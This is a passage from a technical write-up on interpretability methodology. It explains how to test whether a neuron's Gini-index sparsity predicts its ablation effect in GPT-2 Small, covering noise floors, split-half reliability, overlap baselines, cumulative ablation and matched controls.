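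The perplexities support this suspicion. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is about 128,000 for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma. The ablated Llama and Gemma models had far higher perplexities, so they must have concentrated their probability on wrong tokens. Losing information can't explain this by itself, since a model with no information about the text could still spread its probability evenly. At least part of the damage must be what Li and Janson call spoofing. An effect Gini based on zero ablation could therefore be close to its maximum because zero is a bad replacement for a handful of units, even if the model hardly needs the information they carry.

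## How should a comparison of the two measures be run?

GPT-2 Small is convenient for a direct comparison because it has few enough feedforward neurons to ablate each one separately instead of estimating the effects from gradients. It has 12 layers with 3,072 of these neurons each, or 36,864 in total. It is best to settle every choice before computing any correlation, because with two ablation values, two treatments of sign and several metrics to pick from, some combination will probably show agreement by chance.

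### Neurons, tokens and signs

Both measures should use the neuron's activation after the nonlinearity and before the outgoing weights, and both should cover the same tokens. If the Gini index includes every token, the ablation should overwrite the activation at every token too.

Researchers often ablate a unit only at the token where it is most active. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) examined this practice in sparse autoencoder features and found that differences between tokens for the same feature accounted for 67.4% of the variance in ablation effects. A score from one token per neuron would therefore depend heavily on which token the researcher picked.

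Both measures should exclude the first position of each passage. Otherwise, some neurons would have a high Gini index merely because they respond only to the start-of-text marker. In Noël's data, including the first position lowered the share of variance explained by one autoencoder from 0.863 to −3.5.

GPT-2 uses GELU, whose negative outputs are small, so we can set them to zero before computing the index. We can then repeat the calculation with absolute values to see which neurons' ranks depend on that choice. For a model with SwiGLU layers, we would need the separate indices for positive and negative values described earlier.

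We then rank the neurons within each layer, because pooling neurons across layers can reverse a relation that holds within each one. GPT-2's layers do differ; in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, ablating universal neurons had its largest effect in the first layer. While computing the index, we should also record the mean and variance of each neuron's activation, the share of tokens on which it is active and the length of its outgoing weight vector for use in the later control experiments.

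### Ablation value and metric

Mean ablation is the better main choice, because it gives a constant neuron an effect of zero and ignores any constant added to an activation. Zero ablation is a useful second run. Li and Subramani tried both on groups of neurons that their methods had selected for particular tasks, and the accuracy drops from the two ablations correlated at between 0.80 and 0.98. The two may agree less well on single neurons, since they differ most for neurons that are always active, and a large group averages over many kinds of neuron.

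The metric should include the change in loss, the absolute value of that change, and the divergence between the outputs of the intact and ablated networks. When Baroni and colleagues ablated three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium together, the entropy of the output fell by over 3% but the loss changed by only 0.1%, so ranking by loss alone would place such neurons far too low.

The comparison also needs a loss that ablation can change noticeably. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, scored attention heads in models that write out their reasoning before answering. These models usually state the answer in their reasoning before giving it as the final answer, so the loss on the answer tokens was below 0.004 in all four models. In two models with 1.5 billion parameters, choosing which heads to delete by their effect on the answer tokens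 left accuracy 28 and 32 percentage points lower than choosing them by their effect on the reasoning. Averaging GPT-2's loss over all the tokens of ordinary text avoids this problem.

### Rarely active neurons

An on-off neuron that is active on a fraction p of tokens has a standard deviation √((1 − p)/p) times its mean. Over N independent tokens, the relative error in its estimated average activation is therefore

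relative error = √((1 − p) / (pN))

Suppose a neuron is active on one token in 10,000. In a sample of 25,600 tokens, the size that Stolfo and colleagues used, we expect 2.6 active tokens and a relative error of 62%. The neuron also has an 8% chance of never being active in the sample, which would leave its Gini index undefined. With a million tokens, the error falls to 10%. Because text comes in passages on one subject, measuring a neuron that responds to a rare subject takes even more tokens than the formula suggests.

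Sampling error in the Gini index is easy to miss for rarely active neurons because the value changes little. The index is 0.9999 for a neuron active on one token in 10,000 and 0.9998 for a neuron active on two, but chance can easily reverse their order in a small sample. The top of the Gini ranking will then contain many neurons that were active only once or twice. Requiring at least 100 active tokens per neuron prevents this, but it removes the neurons with the highest index, so the researcher should report how many neurons it excludes.

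Using a million tokens per ablation is feasible for GPT-2 Small, although the 36,864 ablations process about 37 billion tokens in total. Ablating a neuron doesn't change the layers before it, so storing their results saves roughly half the work. Anyone who uses gradients instead should multiply activation by gradient at each token before averaging. Guo and colleagues show that the error from multiplying the two averages grows in proportion to the ratio of standard deviation to mean, which is about 100 for this neuron.

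Small samples can give misleading results, as Noël found. Explanations that were statistically significant on 96 passages of text failed on 384, and he withdrew five claims during the project.

### Measuring the noise

A sham ablation changes the neuron's activation by no more than the computer's rounding error. Any change in the loss that follows must come from the calculation itself, so a real ablation's effect can't be distinguished from numerical error unless it is larger than that change.

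Mishra used this check on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with 250,880 feedforward neurons. The median effect of a single neuron on the loss was 0.000024, well below the floor of 0.0001. When he computed the effects separately on two halves of the data, the rankings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.06. The correlation rose to 0.37 for groups of 30 neurons and 0.78 for groups of 100. These results come from one model family, and the neuron effects were gradient estimates that had a rank correlation of 0.65 with real ablations. The rankings might be more consistent in GPT-2 Small, which has far fewer neurons, but this would need to be checked.

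Mishra also compared the effect of ablating each of 50 groups of 100 neurons with the sum of its members' individual effects. Ablating the group raised the loss in 45 cases, while the sum was negative in all 50. He concludes that individual effects cancel, but effects that cancel should give small sums of either sign, and these sums were typically about ten times as large as the group effects. A small error in the same direction in every single-neuron measurement would produce this pattern, because summing 100 measurements multiplies the error by 100. Averaging the signed effects of many sham ablations would reveal such a bias.

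For GPT-2, we can divide the documents into two halves at random and compute both measures on each. The split should keep whole documents together, since neighbouring tokens aren't independent. The correlation between halves is the measure's reliability, and it limits how strongly the two measures can appear to agree. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), a study of how irrelevant context changes language models' answers, gives the formula:

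observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Suppose the reliability is 0.98 for the Gini index and 0.25 for the ablation effect. If the two measures truly ranked the neurons identically, their observed correlation would be only about 0.5, and an observed correlation of −0.2 would imply a true correlation of about −0.4. Doubling the data raises a reliability of r to 2r/(1 + r), so the reliability of the ablation effect would rise from 0.25 to 0.40. The formulas are exact for ordinary correlations under standard assumptions about the noise, and approximate for rank correlations.

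They also require the errors in the two measures to be independent, and the errors aren't independent if both measures use the same text. A sample that happens to contain many active tokens for a neuron lowers its Gini index and raises its average ablation effect, which pushes the correlation down. We can avoid this by comparing the Gini index from one half of the text with the ablation effects from the other half.

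### Rank correlation and overlap

Spearman's correlation uses every neuron in the layer, including the many whose effects are too small to rank reliably. *Emergent Specialization* (2025), which measured single-neuron mean ablation on 25,088 tokens, found most effects close to zero and a tail of large ones. Comparing the top-ranked neurons under each measure therefore helps as well.

Two random lists of 100 neurons from a layer of 3,072 share 100²/3,072 ≈ 3.3 neurons on average. They share seven or more less than 5% of the time, but one such result across twelve layers would be unsurprising. They share none about 3% of the time, so a lack of overlap is only weak evidence that the two rankings are opposed. A better test for opposition is to compare the top of one ranking with the bottom of the other. The overlap between the top-100 ablation lists from the two halves of the data gives a rough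 upper limit for the overlap between the Gini and ablation lists.

Some studies define overlap as the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either list. By that definition, 3.3 shared neurons is an overlap of 0.017, not 0.033. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition to compare six ways of ranking neurons for grammatical properties. In BERT, the method that agreed best with the others had an average overlap of 0.27, compared with 0.021 for a random selection.

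Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, applied an overlap test to another score that is quick to compute, the size of a weight. Their "neuron" is a single weight, so ablating it removes one connection. They ranked the weights of image classifiers by absolute size and by how much accuracy fell when they set each weight to zero, then divided both rankings into tenths. On CIFAR-10, the top tenths overlapped by slightly more than 25%, compared with 10% by chance. Large weights were therefore more likely than others to be important, but about three quarters of the most important tenth were not among the largest tenth.

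The printed formula gives the wrong baseline for the other tenths. It measures how much the overlap between two lists grows as each tenth is added, so its values must add up to 10 over the ten intervals. The plotted values can't add up to 10, because none is much above 0.25. They must instead measure the overlap between the same tenth of both rankings, which would be 10% by chance in every interval.

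Noise may also have lowered the overlap. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that removing one weight from a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise. Their CIFAR-10 test set had 6,000 images, so accuracy could take at most 6,001 values, and in a network with millions of weights, most weights must have tied with others. Loss changes continuously and would have separated them better, but a split-half test would still be needed to show that the ranking wasn't just noise.

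### A repeatable ranking that contradicts ablation

A score can be highly reliable without measuring importance. Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this for input features in *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*. They trained a network to infer four properties of a simulated brain circuit from seven features of its electrical signals. A gate multiplied each feature by a learned weight between 0 and 1, and they scored each feature by the average size of the product. They compared this score with how much accuracy fell when they removed the feature and retrained the network from scratch.

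Over nine training runs, the average Spearman correlation between the two measures was −0.61 for a gate with independent weights and −0.56 for a gate whose weights had to add up to 1. The two gates had a correlation of 0.64 with each other. Removing total signal power did about five times as much damage as removing any other feature, yet one gate ranked it last and the other second to last.

With only seven features, one outlier could produce such a result, so Deshmukh and colleagues repeated the calculation, leaving out each feature in turn. Without total signal power, both correlations were −0.41. Because ablation removed a feature from all five electrodes, they also gave each feature one gate weight across all five, which ruled out a mismatch of units. The cause remains unknown, but later layers may have compensated for a small gate weight with large weights of their own, as outgoing weights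 can for a neuron with small activations.

A comparison in GPT-2 should include the same exclusion test, leaving out the most extreme neurons instead of single features. One advantage over the gate study is that both measures would describe the same trained network.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a similar case in the language model Gemma-3-12B. The highest-scoring connections for open-ended judgement tasks were stable across ten random splits of the data but didn't reproduce the model's behaviour.

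### Cumulative ablation

The model collapses described earlier do not show whether serious damage requires ablating the critical neurons together. Qin and colleagues tested this in two smaller Llama 3.2 models. Setting any one, two or three of four critical neurons to zero did mild damage, but setting all four to zero raised perplexity by up to five or six orders of magnitude.

Cumulative ablation tests groups of neurons without trying every combination. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) removed neurons from the top and bottom of a ranking and compared the damage. For the Gini index, we would ablate the neurons in each layer from highest to lowest, from lowest to highest, in many random orders and in a matched order, recording the loss after every hundred or so neurons.

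To build the matched order, we replace each neuron in the Gini order with one from the same layer that has a similar average activation and outgoing weight norm but a different Gini index. If a neuron has no close match, we leave it out of both curves.

| Pattern of curves | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Loss rises fastest from the high-Gini end and slowest from the low-Gini end | The Gini index and ablation rank groups similarly |
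| Loss rises slowest from the high-Gini end and fastest from the low-Gini end | The rankings are opposed |
| Both ends do less damage than random orders | The most important neurons have intermediate values |
| The high-Gini order does more damage than random orders but no more than the matched order | Average activation and outgoing weights account for the agreement |
| Every curve stays flat, then rises sharply | The layer has many redundant neurons |

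When neurons are redundant, the result can depend heavily on whether ablation starts with the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked neurons. In one layer of a CIFAR-10 network, Amjad and colleagues had to ablate about 250 of the highest-ranked neurons before the network stopped classifying images, although 100 of those neurons were enough for full accuracy.

The comparison needs many random orders. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), a few random sets included crucial neurons, and the spread of the damage kept growing as the researchers drew more sets. Reporting how many random orders did at least as much damage as the Gini order is therefore better than reporting how many standard deviations the Gini order lies from the random mean. With 320 random orders, the smallest p-value this count can give is 1/321.

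#### What to match

A poor control can make an ordinary effect look special. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), massive activations in a small model seemed to recover from disturbances in a way that random channels did not. The random channels had much smaller activations, and the difference disappeared once the researchers used controls with activations of similar size.

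Matching average activation isn't enough to isolate the effect of the Gini index, because among on-off neurons with equal means, variance still rises with the index. A stricter control matches w²σ², the variance multiplied by the squared length of the outgoing weights. For groups, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) builds a control by adding random features until ablating them removes about as much total contribution as ablating the group under test. Even this procedure can't match the direction of the weights, which distinguishes the entropy neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found.

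The size of the intervention can reverse the result of a comparison. Noël compared the rarest tenth of one autoencoder's features with similarly rare features of a random autoencoder. The trained features had about 0.7 times the effect of the random ones, but 1.7 times the effect per unit of change to the running total. After this adjustment, how often a feature was active no longer predicted its effect. The unadjusted effect is still the right measure of what the network loses, because a neuron with small activations contributes less to the output.

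#### Retraining

Retraining after ablation tests whether the rest of the network can learn to replace what it lost. Chen and colleagues set one tenth of the weights to zero, kept them there and retrained the others for 20 epochs. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 recovered from the loss of any tenth except the largest, without which they stayed near chance accuracy (10%) on CIFAR-10. Finer divisions of the largest tenth showed that the lasting damage came from removing weights in a narrow band around the top 0.1%.

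Chen and colleagues note that the failure to recover may partly reflect the amount of capacity removed. They do not report how much the results varied between runs, and their abstract gives a much smaller lasting loss, of 10–20%. Retraining GPT-2 once for each of its 36,864 neurons is impractical. Removing a tenth of one layer's neurons before each retraining would take only four runs per repeat, one each for the highest, lowest, random and matched tenths.

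### Faults that can mislead

| Fault | False result | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled layers | Agreement or disagreement | The correlation changes within layers |
| The same text for both measures | Disagreement | The correlation rises when each measure uses a different half |
| Noisy ablation effects | No relation | The two halves rank the neurons differently |
| Too few active tokens | No relation or disagreement | The top of the Gini list changes between halves |
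| Start-of-text positions included | Agreement or disagreement | The ranking changes without them |
| Zero ablation of always-active neurons | Disagreement | Their effects shrink under mean ablation |
| Redundant neurons | Disagreement | Joint ablation does far more damage than the single effects predict |
| A metric that misses the effect | Disagreement | Loss and divergence give different rankings |
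| Unmatched activation or weight sizes | Agreement | The matched order does as much damage |
| Many settings tried | Agreement or disagreement | The result fails on new text |

Pooling neurons from all layers can inflate the overlap between the two measures' top lists. Two random lists of 100 neurons from the whole of GPT-2 Small would share 0.27 neurons on average. If both measures' top 100 neurons all came from the same layer, the lists would share 3.3 on average, twelve times as many, even if the measures ranked the neurons within that layer independently.

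To avoid the last fault in the table, the researcher needs a third set of documents and should use it only once, after fixing the neurons, ablation value, metric and list length.
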